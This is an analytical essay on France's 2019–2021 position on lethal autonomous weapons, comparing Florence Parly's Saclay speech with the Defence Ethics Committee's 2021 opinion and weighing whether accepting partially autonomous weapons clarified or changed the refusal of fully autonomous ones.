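# France and autonomous weapons, 2019–2021: refusing full autonomy, accepting partial autonomy

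## What the minister refused in 2019 and what the ethics committee accepted in 2021

An autonomous weapon, in the broadest sense, is one that can find and attack a target without a person directing each step. Two texts are central to the French argument over such weapons. In *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, a speech on 5 April 2019 at the Saclay research campus near Paris, the armed forces minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not deploy lethal weapons that act fully autonomously. The Defence Ethics Committee, a permanent body that advises the minister, endorsed that refusal in its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* of 29 April 2021, and found that lethal weapons with partial autonomy could be acceptable under conditions.

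The ethics committee distinguished three kinds of weapon. An automated weapon reacts in a fixed way to a fixed trigger, as when a naval mine detects a warship and explodes. A partially autonomous lethal weapon (SALIA in French, PALWS in English) can carry out the critical functions that lead to the use of force, which are identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target. It does so within a framework that commanders set for each mission, specifying the target, area, time limit, constraints and rules of engagement. A fully autonomous lethal weapon (SALA, or LAWS in English) can change its own rules, go beyond that framework and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. In 2020, two French members of parliament, Gouttefarde and de Ganay, had defined SALA differently, as any weapon able to choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment.

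Both texts mention the Geneva talks, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, discuss autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, and France raised the subject with them in 2013. In November 2026 the 128 parties agreed to spend two years elaborating an international instrument, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether future measures would be legally binding, which CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

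### The Saclay speech

Parly spent most of the speech making the case for military AI. She wanted it to sift intelligence, help plan operations, predict breakdowns and speed up cyber defence. She turned to weapons about a third of the way through, saying she knew the question was on many people's minds.

She was referring to SALA, which campaigners call "killer robots". She described them as weapons able to act without any human supervision, change the mission people had given them, and even assign themselves new ones. She said "very categorically" that no such weapon existed in any theatre of operations. But she thought irresponsible states might one day develop them and non-state groups might get hold of them, so she wanted the Geneva talks to continue and to produce rules.

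Parly said President Macron had already given the answer on France's own conduct. France would not let a fully autonomous machine beyond all human control decide who lives and who dies. She said such machines went against all of France's principles and were of no operational interest to a state whose armed forces respect international law. France would not deploy them. She closed with the line "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day", which the committee later cited as the source of the French refusal.

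Parly set three principles for the AI that France would build: respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the permanent responsibility of the chain of command. Human control means people's authority and practical ability to direct, limit and stop a weapon's use of force. Parly did not say how much control is sufficient. She came closest when she said that all French weapons, present and future, would remain subordinate to human command, whatever their degree of automation or even autonomy. This required people to define and validate the weapons' rules of operation, use and engagement, and to exercise sufficient control over the systems in the field. She also said that AI would not change the limits set by international humanitarian law, which requires forces to distinguish combatants from civilians and to keep harm to civilians proportionate. She had also decided to strengthen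 the legal review of new French weapons.

None of this slowed the investment plan. Parly said the ministry would put AI "in all our systems" and spend €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025 on the core of the technology. The total would be much higher if it included every weapon programme that would use AI, from the Rafale fighter to Scorpion, the army's programme of networked combat vehicles. In *Discours de Florence Parly, ministre des Armées, sur l'intelligence artificielle de défense*, Parly (2021) later reported €102 million for 2020 and more than €110 million for 2021, in line with the plan. She conceded at Saclay that some AI methods were too immature for critical uses, and mentioned systems that a strip of sticky tape could defeat. She favoured research and controlled development in response. She thought an outright ban could not resolve the legitimate questions about AI in military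 systems, just as it could not for driverless cars.

In the speech, the minister also promised an ethics committee, which would deal first with emerging technologies and their use in defence. She said France would be the first major military power to have a permanent body of this kind.

Parly restated the position for foreign readers in an English article that Defense News published on 2 December 2019. The article repeats, nearly word for word, the description of the weapons, the refusal and the three principles from April. In this version, Terminator "will never march down the Champs-Elysées on Bastille Day". The article omits the passage placing weapons of every degree of autonomy under human command.

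### The committee and its task

Parly created the committee by ministerial order on 17 July 2019. The *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (Bulletin officiel des armées, 2019) allows it to make proposals and recommendations on ethics but gives it no say over the conduct of current operations or pending litigation. The committee sends its opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. The minister appoints all 18 members, eight of them on proposals from the chief of the defence staff, the head of the arms procurement agency and the ministry's secretary-general for administration. The chair must come from outside the ministry's serving staff.

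The first chair was Bernard Pêcheur, a retired section president of the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law and is France's highest administrative court. The vice-chair, General Henri Bentégeat, was a former chief of the defence staff. The other members included a neurologist, a historian, a banker, serving officers and procurement engineers. Some members had backgrounds close to the subject. The Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense* names Catherine Tessier, a research director at the national aerospace laboratory ONERA, and Colonel Bruno Paupy, a fighter pilot who had commanded a drone squadron.

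At the committee's launch on 10 January 2020, Parly (2020), in *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, gave it two subjects: the "augmented soldier" and the ethical rules for autonomous weapon systems, which she expected to develop strongly in every army in the world. She said people often reduced the second subject to SALA, and repeated that France would never hand a life-or-death decision to a machine acting fully autonomously and outside all human control. But other military powers might choose differently, and she wanted considered answers ready for attacks on military AI in European and international debates. She asked for first views by the summer of 2020. The full opinion came in April 2021.

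### Two definitions

The Defence Ethics Committee set out to build a method for classifying weapons rather than examine them case by case. It excluded remotely piloted drones and non-lethal systems that only help people decide, but included cyber weapons that could kill, for example by attacking a hospital or a power plant. It also tried to avoid words that make machines sound human. It used "autonomy" as roboticists do, to mean that a machine computes and carries out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, according to specifications that people have written.

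To count as a SALA, a lethal weapon must meet three conditions, all of them required because the definition joins them with "and". First, it must be "programmed to be capable of changing its own rules of operation", especially the rules on engaging targets. The word "programmed" reflects the Defence Ethics Committee's insistence that autonomy depends on automation, which depends on software written by people, who write even the rules that allow a system to disregard its rules. Second, the change must go "beyond a determined framework of use", so picking a new route within the area its commander assigned does not make a weapon a SALA. Third, the weapon must be able to compute decisions and act on them without any "assessment of the situation" by human commanders. In military usage, this phrase means the reasoning by which a commander considers every factor bearing on the situation and decides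 how to accomplish the mission.

A SALIA is a lethal weapon, combining automation and software, to which commanders can assign tasks "after assessing the situation and under their responsibility", an assessment that is missing in a SALA. The tasks may belong to critical functions, and the committee counts engagement among these, so in principle a commander can delegate opening fire as well as searching for a target. The assignment holds only "within time and space limits and under conditions". The weapon must include technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures and misuse and stop commanders from giving up their duties to assess the situation and report. A SALIA cannot compute lethal decisions that would change its own field of operation.

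How freely commanders may delegate the decision to open fire is less settled than the definition suggests. Further on, the Defence Ethics Committee calls it "fair to wonder" whether targeting and firing are special functions and whether a SALIA may have them at all. Its answer is to conduct a risk analysis for each function to determine whether the armed forces can legitimately assign it to a machine, and on what basis.

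The committee wants the boundary between the two classes to rest on technical or organisational safeguards, such as certification and design measures, as well as on people using a weapon properly. This is partly because the committee could not rule out exceptional cases in which commanders might accept a weapon that exceeds its specifications.

The French and English versions of the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) use different names for SALIA. The French original calls them *systèmes d'armes létaux intégrant de l'autonomie*, lethal weapon systems "integrating autonomy". The official English version calls them "partially autonomous lethal weapon systems", a name the committee itself suggested in a footnote. The French name leaves open how much autonomy the systems have, while the English one specifies that it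 is limited. The versions also differ in smaller ways. In the French text, the committee accepts SALIA because their autonomy is limited *or* because commanders keep control of their use. The English text replaces "or" with "and", which makes the acceptance sound stricter. It also omits a passage where the French text glosses SALA as "fully autonomous systems".

### Why the committee refused one class

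The Defence Ethics Committee called the government's renunciation of SALA "unquestionably sound" and gave four reasons. Using these weapons would break the chain of command. It would conflict with the constitutional principle that the state must have free use of its armed forces, a principle the committee derives from the articles on the powers of the president and the government. It would give no assurance that humanitarian law would be followed. And it would contradict French military ethics, which the committee sums up as honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity.

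The committee illustrates its legal reason with the example of a soldier facing someone who has an adult's build and a child's features and is pointing a weapon. What the soldier should do depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals in the surroundings, and soldiers do not always resolve the dilemma the same way. The committee considers programming a machine to resolve it a technological challenge. This argument rests on what machines could do in 2021, so better technology could weaken it. The arguments from command and the constitution would still apply, because a weapon that rewrites its mission takes the decision away from the people accountable for it, however accurately it shoots. The committee also feared an identity crisis within the forces and a loss of support among French citizens.

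Parly's refusal at Saclay concerned deployment. The Defence Ethics Committee wanted the refusal to extend to manufacture and export as well, and to entail preventing the use of SALA. The committee argued that France should keep researching autonomy in weapons, so as not to fall behind and to be able to defend itself if a hostile state or a terrorist group used SALA. It asked for strict ethical and legal oversight of this research to prevent a gradual slide towards weapons that could escape human control.

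### Why it accepted the other, and on what terms

The Defence Ethics Committee groups the benefits it expects from SALIA under five terms. Performance mainly concerns speed and numbers, because hypersonic missiles and swarms of small armed drones could leave defenders too little time to react unaided. Pertinence covers handling masses of sensor data and penetrating strong air defences. Precision means more accurate strikes and better estimates of collateral damage. Protection means keeping soldiers away from explosives or contaminated ground, and permanence means staying on station longer than a crew could. The committee offers no trial results or combat records to support these expectations.

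The committee's opinion treats the risks as equally real. Local populations, the French public and soldiers might reject the use of force without human intervention. Systems built on machine learning may produce results that nobody can explain, and if they keep learning during a mission, they may behave in ways their users never intended. Attackers can corrupt training data or take over a weapon remotely. When a SALIA destroys a non-hostile aircraft, investigators may struggle to determine whether to blame the operator, the commander who chose the system or the designers who failed to document a risk. Leaders might use such weapons too readily because no French soldier's life is at stake.

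The hardest of these risks comes from the speed of combat. Commanders want SALIA mainly because combat is getting faster than people can follow, and the Defence Ethics Committee acknowledges that the same speed gradually pushes people out of the process. Operators come to trust the machine blindly or lose confidence in their ability to take over. The committee warns against treating a human as the last resort when the automated functions cannot handle a situation.

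For that reason, the ministry should consider designing or using SALIA only if five guarantees, each named with a C, are all in place. Command means an unbroken chain of responsibility and control. Control of risks means technical and operational validation, with systematic feedback from use. Compliance means legal checks throughout a weapon's life, and competence means training soldiers and making the authorities aware of the issues. Confidence means qualifying the automated critical functions and keeping control over the hardware and software.

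Twenty-five guidelines turn these headings into instructions. Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. A SALIA should never operate without a framework of use, or be able to leave that framework without the chain of command's intervention. Even in urgent cases, commanders must receive an alert and explicitly validate any new framework. The Defence Ethics Committee is less firm on other points. It calls for emergency deactivation systems only "if necessary", and its guideline on learning during a mission requires only that someone specify the conditions, although in its discussion the committee recommends keeping machine learning for off-line use.

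## The case for a clarification and the case for a change

France refused fully autonomous lethal weapons in both 2019 and 2021, so the two readings differ over weapons with less autonomy. On the clarification reading, French officials had always meant to refuse only a narrow class of weapons, and the Defence Ethics Committee merely named those they had never refused. On the change reading, the public heard a general promise in 2019 to refuse autonomous weapons, and two years later the committee accepted weapons that may open fire without a person approving each shot. Which reading is right depends largely on whether the decision people must keep is to send a weapon on a mission within set limits or to fire at a particular target.

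### The French record before the opinion

The case for a clarification starts in Geneva, where France used a narrow definition of SALA well before the Saclay speech. In April 2016, it submitted three papers to an informal meeting of experts. *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (de Ganay and Gouttefarde, 2020), a report by two members of parliament for the National Assembly, summarises all three. One paper described a SALA as completely autonomous, unlike remotely operated systems, with no human supervision and the ability to adapt without human intervention or approval. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots later quoted this paper's statement that weapons under human supervision are not SALA in *Keeping Control* (2021).

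By July 2020, the French position was already very close to the committee's later definition. As de Ganay and Gouttefarde described it, France took full autonomy to mean that a weapon could set its own objectives and change the framework and purpose of its mission without human approval, with no human supervision and outside any chain of command. France's *Possible consensus recommendations in relation to the clarification, consideration and development* (2021), a later paper for the Geneva talks, uses nearly the same words. The committee therefore did not invent the narrow meaning to make room for SALIA.

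France had once used a broader definition, however. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, a scholar who later sat on the ethics committee, recorded it in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy Geneva Debates*, his 2016 account of the talks. It defines a SALA as a mobile system that adapts to its surroundings, selects a target on its own and opens fire without any human intervention or approval. Read literally, this would cover a drone that chooses and attacks targets by itself, even within an area and a time limit set by a commander. The ethics committee would class the same drone as a SALIA. The French definition did narrow, then, but mostly before the period in dispute, since Parly at Saclay was already describing weapons that change their own mission.

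On SALA themselves, the French position hardened between 2016 and 2019. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that France had publicly renounced the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2013. But in another of the 2016 papers, France said it would consider developing or using SALA only if they proved to comply fully with international law, which is a condition rather than a renunciation. In 2018, President Macron declared himself "categorically opposed" to such weapons because they would abolish all accountability, and said that a human being had to give the green light.

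In 2019, the parties to the CCW also endorsed eleven guiding principles, which de Ganay and Gouttefarde credit to French initiative. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, and new weapons must operate within a responsible human chain of command. People and machines may interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. The principle on interaction supports the clarification reading because it leaves room for control that people exercise when they design a weapon or plan its mission, as well as when it fires.

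The ministry was also open about its interest in partial autonomy. In September 2019, it published *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la défense*, a strategy based on the work of its AI task force. According to de Rochegonde's *Deus ex machina* (2022), the strategy warned that some powers saw cheap military AI as a chance to upset the international balance. De Ganay and Gouttefarde listed what the forces hoped to gain from autonomy, and the ethics committee's 2021 list is much the same.

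The two members of parliament spent almost seven months on their study and held about thirty hearings. They concluded that SALA did not exist but might appear in the medium term, and that lethal weapons with more autonomy would certainly appear soon. They expected quicker progress in the air and at sea than on land, where the terrain varies and civilians live among combatants. One example in the air was the escort drones planned for Europe's future combat aircraft, which could protect the pilot or draw enemy fire. Gérard de Boisboissel, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy, went further in his evidence. He thought weapons with some supervised autonomy in the firing decision itself would inevitably appear in the coming decades, because they react faster than people, can face mass attacks and do not tire.

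Some of the vocabulary was also already in use. De Boisboissel distinguished semi-autonomous lethal weapons, which he called SALSA, from SALA. His SALSA included weapons that choose a target and decide to fire, provided that a supervisor can switch them off. Officers at the forces' joint doctrine centre also preferred the terms "semi-autonomous" and "fully autonomous" for automated systems. On this evidence, the committee clarified a distinction that French specialists were already making.

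On the decision to fire, the parliamentary report supports the case for a change. De Ganay and Gouttefarde accepted that a commander might delegate part of a mission to a machine, but wrote that an autonomous system could in no case make the decision to fire. They reasoned that the commander would then be unable to assess the threat and weigh it against the rules of engagement and the wider tactical situation. At most, a commander might switch an armed robot to a semi-automatic mode. Nine months later, the ethics committee included engagement among the functions that commanders may assign to a SALIA.

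The two did not speak for the ministry, and their "in no case" was less absolute than it sounds. They described the French navy's SENIT combat system without objecting to it, although in automatic mode it can reassign weapons and fire at incoming missiles within a fraction of a second. But they had questioned the ministry's officials at length. If they came away believing that France would never let an autonomous weapon decide to fire, others could reasonably have believed it too.

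### Jeangène Vilmer's defence of the opinion

Jeangène Vilmer presented the opinion to American readers on 2 June 2021, in the online magazine War on the Rocks. He was then a member of the committee and the director of IRSEM, the armed forces ministry's institute for strategic research, but he wrote in his own name. He found "nothing radically new" in the opinion for people who had closely followed the international debate, since scholars and non-governmental organisations had already made most, if not all, of its recommendations. The recommendations interested him because they now came from a committee set up by a defence ministry and had legal, scientific and operational arguments behind them.

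He judges novelty against the international debate, so his verdict does not settle whether France changed its position. An idea already familiar in Geneva can still be new as advice to a French minister. He concedes part of the point, calling the category of partially autonomous weapons a terminological innovation in French, especially in a ministerial document.

He counters with an American precedent. In 2012, the United States became the first country to issue guidelines on autonomy in weapons, and these already distinguished autonomous from semi-autonomous systems. A middle category was therefore not unusual among France's allies. He adds, however, that the two countries define their categories differently, so American officials might not put the same weapons in it.

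Parly's words after the committee's opinion suggest that the French position had not changed. In May 2021, as Jeangène Vilmer reports, she declared that "France says and will always say no to killer robots", then repeated her formula from Saclay about machines beyond all human control. But the formula proves little about SALIA, because it does not cover weapons that stay under some human control. She could have repeated it whether or not her view of those weapons had changed.

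### The arguments for a change

People outside the ministry could easily read the 2019 promise as a refusal of "killer robots" in general. The Terminator line came without a definition, and Parly's English article omitted her remark about weapons with some autonomy.

There is some evidence that informed listeners heard the broader promise. De Ganay and Gouttefarde took evidence from the Stop Killer Robots campaign, a coalition of 160 organisations whose French branch Human Rights Watch coordinates. According to their summary, the campaigners described the red line in Macron's and Parly's speeches as a refusal to give a machine the power to kill, without the word "fully". This is thin evidence, because it is a paraphrase and the same campaigners also spoke of "entirely autonomous weapons". They said French policy gave the promise no credible effect, and they wanted an international treaty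 banning the weapons. Bénédicte Jeannerod, the director of Human Rights Watch France, told the two members of parliament that the Geneva principles were not an adequate response. All these criticisms came at least nine months before the committee's opinion.

A defender of the clarification reading can reply that a minister isn't responsible for how others understood her words. Parly defined the weapons she was refusing and said that French weapons with some autonomy would remain under human command. This is a good reply for anyone who reads the whole speech. It is less convincing for people who knew only the slogan, because they had no reason to expect that France would later name a class of acceptable autonomous weapons.

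The second argument for a change is that the ethics committee gave an official name to the category of weapons between the automated and the fully autonomous, and judged that weapons in it could be acceptable under conditions, even if they open fire themselves. French specialists had labels for such weapons before April 2021, but de Boisboissel's SALSA was a researcher's term and carried no approval. The committee's judgment goes beyond explaining a refusal, because a government can refuse fully autonomous weapons without saying whether it would accept partially autonomous ones.

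Whether the committee's position contradicts earlier promises depends on what Macron meant by the green light. The committee kept to his words if a commander can give it by approving a mission against defined targets in a defined area, but departed from them if someone must give it for each shot. His remark fits either meaning, and the committee was unsure whether firing deserves special treatment. It is easier to establish that France changed what it openly declared acceptable than that its leaders changed what they privately intended.

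Jeangène Vilmer himself raised another objection. He asked whether France, by limiting SALA to fully autonomous weapons, was rejecting "something nobody ever wanted" and thereby legitimising the more realistic weapons. He called this "a legitimate concern".

France gave up little by refusing full autonomy, and most of the evidence for this comes from supporters of its policy. Parly saw no operational interest in SALA for France. Ministry officials told de Ganay and Gouttefarde that no state could risk letting a weapon escape its control. The specialists they heard could imagine only two uses for such weapons: a terrorist attack, and a retreating army leaving them behind like a minefield. Claire Legras, the ministry's director of legal affairs, said that a purely autonomous system would fail even the first stage of the French legal review. Jeangène Vilmer agrees that nobody wants full autonomy,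 because a weapon that sets its own rules would be unpredictable.

France also had a practical reason to keep the definition narrow. De Ganay and Gouttefarde warned that a broad understanding of "lethal" and "autonomous" could lead to a ban on existing systems that part of French defence relies on. They devoted the third part of their report to arguing that the debate on SALA must not hold back work on autonomy in general. This argument may have been in good faith, since a ban that covered missile defences would leave ships and cities more exposed. But the narrow definition protected French programmes as well as making the debate clearer.

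Jeangène Vilmer replies that the committee's aim was rigour, and that it did not intend to legitimise any category of autonomous weapon. People treat autonomy as a yes-or-no property and then presume that an autonomous weapon must be fully autonomous, but designers can add autonomy by degrees. He argues that rejecting SALA does not mean approving SALIA, because a SALIA's legitimacy depends on whether it meets several criteria. In his view, the distinction directs the discussion towards the weapons that matter.

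Jeangène Vilmer's reply about intentions does not address the worry, which is about effects. His point about degrees is sound, but a critic could accept it and still draw the line lower on the scale, at the decision to fire. His appeal to criteria is the best part of the answer. If the committee's conditions would stop the armed forces from using some weapon they want, its acceptance of SALIA is not blanket approval. The rule that a SALIA must never leave its framework of use without involving the chain of command might do that. He names several existing weapons that might count as partially autonomous, but none that the conditions would exclude. He has an answer to the charge of blanket approval, but not to the charge that France gave up little by refusing full autonomy, which he more or less grants.

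Still, France gives up little by refusing fully autonomous weapons only as long as nobody wants them. If an enemy acquired them, as Parly and the committee both feared, France would have bound itself not to respond in kind. A treaty would bind others as well. Yet in 2017 France and Germany had proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct instead of a ban, and de Ganay and Gouttefarde praised France for regarding a preventive ban as pointless while SALA did not exist. This is awkward for defenders of the French position, because if no serious army wants such weapons, banning them should be easy.

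### How observers received the opinion

The Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a German group critical of militarisation, responded to Jeangène Vilmer's article with a single paragraph, *Frankreich* (2021), on 4 June 2021. IMI saw a push to let autonomous systems do almost everything, as long as a person takes the final decision. It objected that no one could take that decision competently, given the speed and the amount of material. The committee had raised much the same problem about speed. But its conditions do not require a person to take the final decision before every shot, so its opinion was, if anything, open to a stronger objection than IMI's.

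Later that year, campaigners and peace researchers wrote about the French definition or French diplomacy. In *Keeping Control*, Stop Killer Robots cited France's 2016 exclusion of supervised weapons alongside the British government's belief that SALA "do not, and may never, exist". The comparison concerns the older French paper, not the committee's definition, but the British belief shows how a narrow definition can leave a category empty.

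Brabant (2021) did not mention the committee's opinion in *Robots tueurs*, a report for GRIP, a Belgian peace research group that had joined the Stop Killer Robots campaign in October 2020. He listed France among the countries whose companies make or develop autonomous weapons, though the French drone swarm he described was unarmed. He viewed French diplomacy fairly favourably, placing France with states that were not leading the way but were open to progress. He cited a joint call by France and Germany for states to commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous weapons operating completely outside the human chain of command. Their call went further than Parly's refusal to deploy such weapons. Brabant also criticised as too restrictive a draft definition of the weapons to be banned, but he did not say whose it was, so this cannot be read as criticism of the French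 definition.

De Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute Ifri, gave the most direct support for the view that France had changed its position in May 2022. She wrote that the distinction between SALA and SALIA allows France to get round ethical obstacles by using SALA as a foil, and so to take part in the technological race. She thought it unlikely that anyone could build SALA by 2040. She also wrote that some supporters of a ban had adjusted their position for fear of falling behind an adversary, citing the ethics committee as an example.

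De Rochegonde believed that limits on area, time, targets and munitions could keep a SALIA within the law and French ethics, and she wrote her study for a research programme steered by the staffs of the three armed services. Her charge that the distinction is convenient is more persuasive because she welcomed the result. Her example is weaker, because the committee had issued no earlier opinion on autonomous weapons to retreat from. The convenience also predates 2021, since Parly had already paired the refusal of full autonomy with a large AI programme at Saclay.

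## Which weapons fall on which side of the French line

How convenient the French distinction is depends on which weapons it allows. The Defence Ethics Committee's test is whether a weapon can change its own rules and leave the framework its commander set. Most other definitions use the simpler test of whether a weapon can select and engage a target without human intervention. Many weapons can do the second but not the first, and the two readings of French policy differ over these weapons. Anyone who had the simpler test in mind in 2019 understood France to be promising to refuse them.

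### The broader test

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once someone has activated them, need no "further human intervention" to select and engage targets. Such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, so the user cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, quotes an older and fuller ICRC definition, in which selecting covers searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking covers neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

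The Geneva negotiators have settled on a similar definition. The chair's draft of June 2026, quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the person operating them. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a post based on Sari's paper, treats selecting targets without human intervention as the core of the definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair restored the word "identify" together with an extra clause, because of concerns that the word would narrow the definition. The worry was probably that a state could tell a weapon what kind of target to look for and then argue that people had identified the target.

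The group of experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to United Nations transcripts. Earlier that day, according to an automatic transcript, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph. Under that understanding, a system is judged by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and a weapon that picks its own targets from a category set by people still counts as autonomous. The chair distinguished such a category from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation.

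In their 2020 report, the members of parliament de Ganay and Gouttefarde defined a SALA as a weapon that can choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment. They took this definition from Jeangène Vilmer, who presented it to them as commonly accepted internationally. Apart from the changing environment, it is close to the ICRC's wording. Three pages later, they narrowed it using a six-level scale by Thierry Berthier, a researcher associated with the Saint-Cyr military academy. At level 3, a weapon proposes a target and waits for permission to fire. At level 4, it decides to fire, but a supervisor can switch it off. At level 5, nobody can regain control except by destroying it. De Ganay and Gouttefarde had little doubt that only level 5 corresponds to a SALA. A level 4 weapon is therefore a SALA under the report's broad definition but not under its narrow one. When the ethics committee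 listed other definitions, it quoted only the broad one.

These definitions serve different purposes, so comparing them by breadth alone would be unfair. The ICRC wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others, so it can call a weapon autonomous without asking anyone to give it up. Cottier makes the same point about the older ICRC wording, which sets the scope of legal analysis before anyone decides which systems are a problem. France refuses every weapon that meets its definition of SALA, which gives it a reason to define SALA narrowly.

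### One munition in three versions

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds a target. It will search a set area for 30 minutes and strike any radar vehicle it recognises. Nobody will approve the strike, but the crew can call the munition back by radio.

Under the ethics committee's definition, this munition is a SALIA, because the commander assessed the situation before the launch and set the target, area and time, which the munition cannot alter. Under the ICRC's definition, it is an autonomous weapon, because the commander knows that it will hit a radar vehicle but not which one, or who will be standing next to it. It is also autonomous under the Geneva text, because it chooses its target from a category, "radar vehicles". If scouts had located three particular vehicles and the commander had assigned it those, the chair's explanation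 would suggest that it was not autonomous. Under de Ganay and Gouttefarde's wording, the munition is a SALA, assuming that an area with moving vehicles counts as a changing environment. However, it is at level 4 on their scale, which means it is not a SALA.

If an operator must confirm each strike, all the definitions put the munition outside the fully autonomous class. But if the crew can switch confirmation off, the munition is still capable of striking alone. On the Geneva chair's understanding, it would then remain an autonomous weapon even if an operator approved every shot. The ethics committee might not even call the version with confirmation a SALIA, since its opinion excludes systems that only help people decide.

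In the last version, nobody confirms the strikes and the munition may extend its own search area if it finds nothing. The ICRC and the Geneva negotiators would class it as they did the first version. For the ethics committee, however, it matters whether the commander approved an outer limit beforehand. If so, the extension stays within the framework and the munition is still a SALIA. Without such a limit, the munition can leave its framework and attack somewhere no commander has assessed, perhaps a town. It then meets two of the three conditions for a SALA.

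It is arguable whether the weapon meets the remaining condition, that it changes its own rules. A munition that follows a fixed instruction to widen its search has not changed its rules. The committee probably meant to include it, because its definition covers weapons whose programmers wrote rules for disregarding the rules. On a strict reading, however, the definitions leave a gap, and such a munition is neither a SALA nor an acceptable SALIA.

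The table shows whether the munition meets each definition. The French definition covers "fully autonomous" weapons, while the ICRC and Geneva definitions cover "autonomous" weapons.

| Definition | Strikes without approval | Operator confirms each strike | Extends its own search area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence Ethics Committee | No | No | Yes, unless a commander set an outer limit |
| De Ganay and Gouttefarde, wording | Yes | No | Yes |
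| De Ganay and Gouttefarde, six-level scale | No, while the crew can recall it | No | No, while the crew can recall it |
| ICRC | Yes | No, if it cannot strike without confirmation | Yes |
| Geneva text, September 2026 | Yes | No, if it cannot strike without confirmation | Yes |

The first version matters most for French policy. An appendix to the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion reproduces the definitions of the forces' joint doctrine centre. Under these, a semi-autonomous system carries out its tasks without human intervention, within strict limits of space and time. The committee notes that a weapon the ICRC calls autonomous could be semi-autonomous in French doctrine, and that the difference is significant for classifying certain weapons already in service.

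Like France, Cottier, who became rapporteur after Gouttefarde resigned, distinguished fully from partially autonomous weapons, but he drew the line differently, at "meaningful human control". He considered weapons that select and kill without such control to be already unlawful. The first version of the munition could fall on either side of his line, because he accepted that people can exercise control when they design or activate a weapon, but added that they may also need to intervene while it is selecting and attacking targets.

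### Mines, ship guns and loitering munitions

The committee's examples of automated weapons are the naval mine and the proximity fuze, which detonates an air-to-air missile near its target. Each links one main sensor to one reaction. Pelliard, who directs a French observatory on the navy's future, points out in *Ethique et systèmes d'armes autonomes* that a mine nevertheless engages its target alone. He thinks every word of the 2020 parliamentary definition counts. He does not call a homing weapon a SALA, even if it chooses its target by sound or heat, because people have fixed the conditions for using force. On his reading, a SALA would analyse its surroundings and decide for itself whether those conditions were met. His line falls somewhere between the committee's and the ICRC's.

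The Phalanx, an American gun that defends ships against missiles, is harder to place. Once in service, it detects, classifies and engages targets without human intervention. The Defence Ethics Committee does not explicitly classify it, but cites it, when discussing the risks of SALIA, as an example of how hard it can be to establish responsibility after an accident. The committee says such guns can select and neutralise targets without human intervention, and explains "select" in almost the same words as the older ICRC definition. In effect, it accepts that weapons meeting that definition are already in use.

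De Ganay and Gouttefarde put the Phalanx with the automated systems because it always responds to a known threat in the same way and cannot adapt if its environment changes. They excluded Israel's Iron Dome for the same reason, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can fire without human intervention, partly because it does not move. Jeangène Vilmer likewise counts "some air defense systems" as automated, without naming any. The five guarantees in the committee's opinion apply to SALIA, so they do not cover the Phalanx if it is merely automated.

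A weapon's name is little help in classifying it. The full French name of the SCALP cruise missile includes the word "autonome", but de Ganay and Gouttefarde regard it as an automated weapon. France's F21 torpedo uses AI to find and engage the target the crew has assigned. Pelliard asks whether it might hit the wrong target, though a human still decides whether to fire. The torpedo would probably fall outside the Geneva text if the crew assigned it a particular ship.

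The real weapons closest to the invented munition are the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, both loitering munitions. Jeangène Vilmer wrote that they could count as partially autonomous, along with an American family of cooperating glide bombs and the drone warship Sea Hunter. Less than three months earlier, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya had called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon. Article 36, a group that works on weapons policy, quoted the panel's report that such weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

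Both classifications can be right, because the panel described a weapon that finds its targets alone and Jeangène Vilmer was thinking of one that cannot rewrite its rules. The panel also named drones and other loitering munitions in the same passage, so its account does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and hit anyone unaided. A reader who took the panel's term from the news and the French refusal from Parly's speech would have concluded that France had ruled out the Kargu-2, but on Jeangène Vilmer's classification, France could accept such a weapon if it met the committee's conditions.

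### Paragraph 55 and the safeguards

The Defence Ethics Committee's line is less firm than the worked example suggests. Paragraph 55 of its opinion allows for exceptional cases in which overriding the specifications, meaning the mission's limits in space and time, would bring an operational advantage and so be acceptable to commanders. A French commander might therefore sometimes want the behaviour for which France refuses SALA.

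The passage may mean only that a commander can decide to override the specifications, in which case a person is still in charge. It may also mean that the software exceeds them and the commander accepts the result. The rule that commanders must explicitly validate any new framework, even in an emergency, supports the first reading. But in paragraph 118 the committee says that a SALIA may carry machine-learning software capable of changing its own rules during a mission, so that ability cannot be what separates the two classes. The difference must be whether something stops the weapon from leaving its framework without human consent. Two munitions could therefore run much the same software, but only the one with a working safeguard of this kind would be a SALIA.

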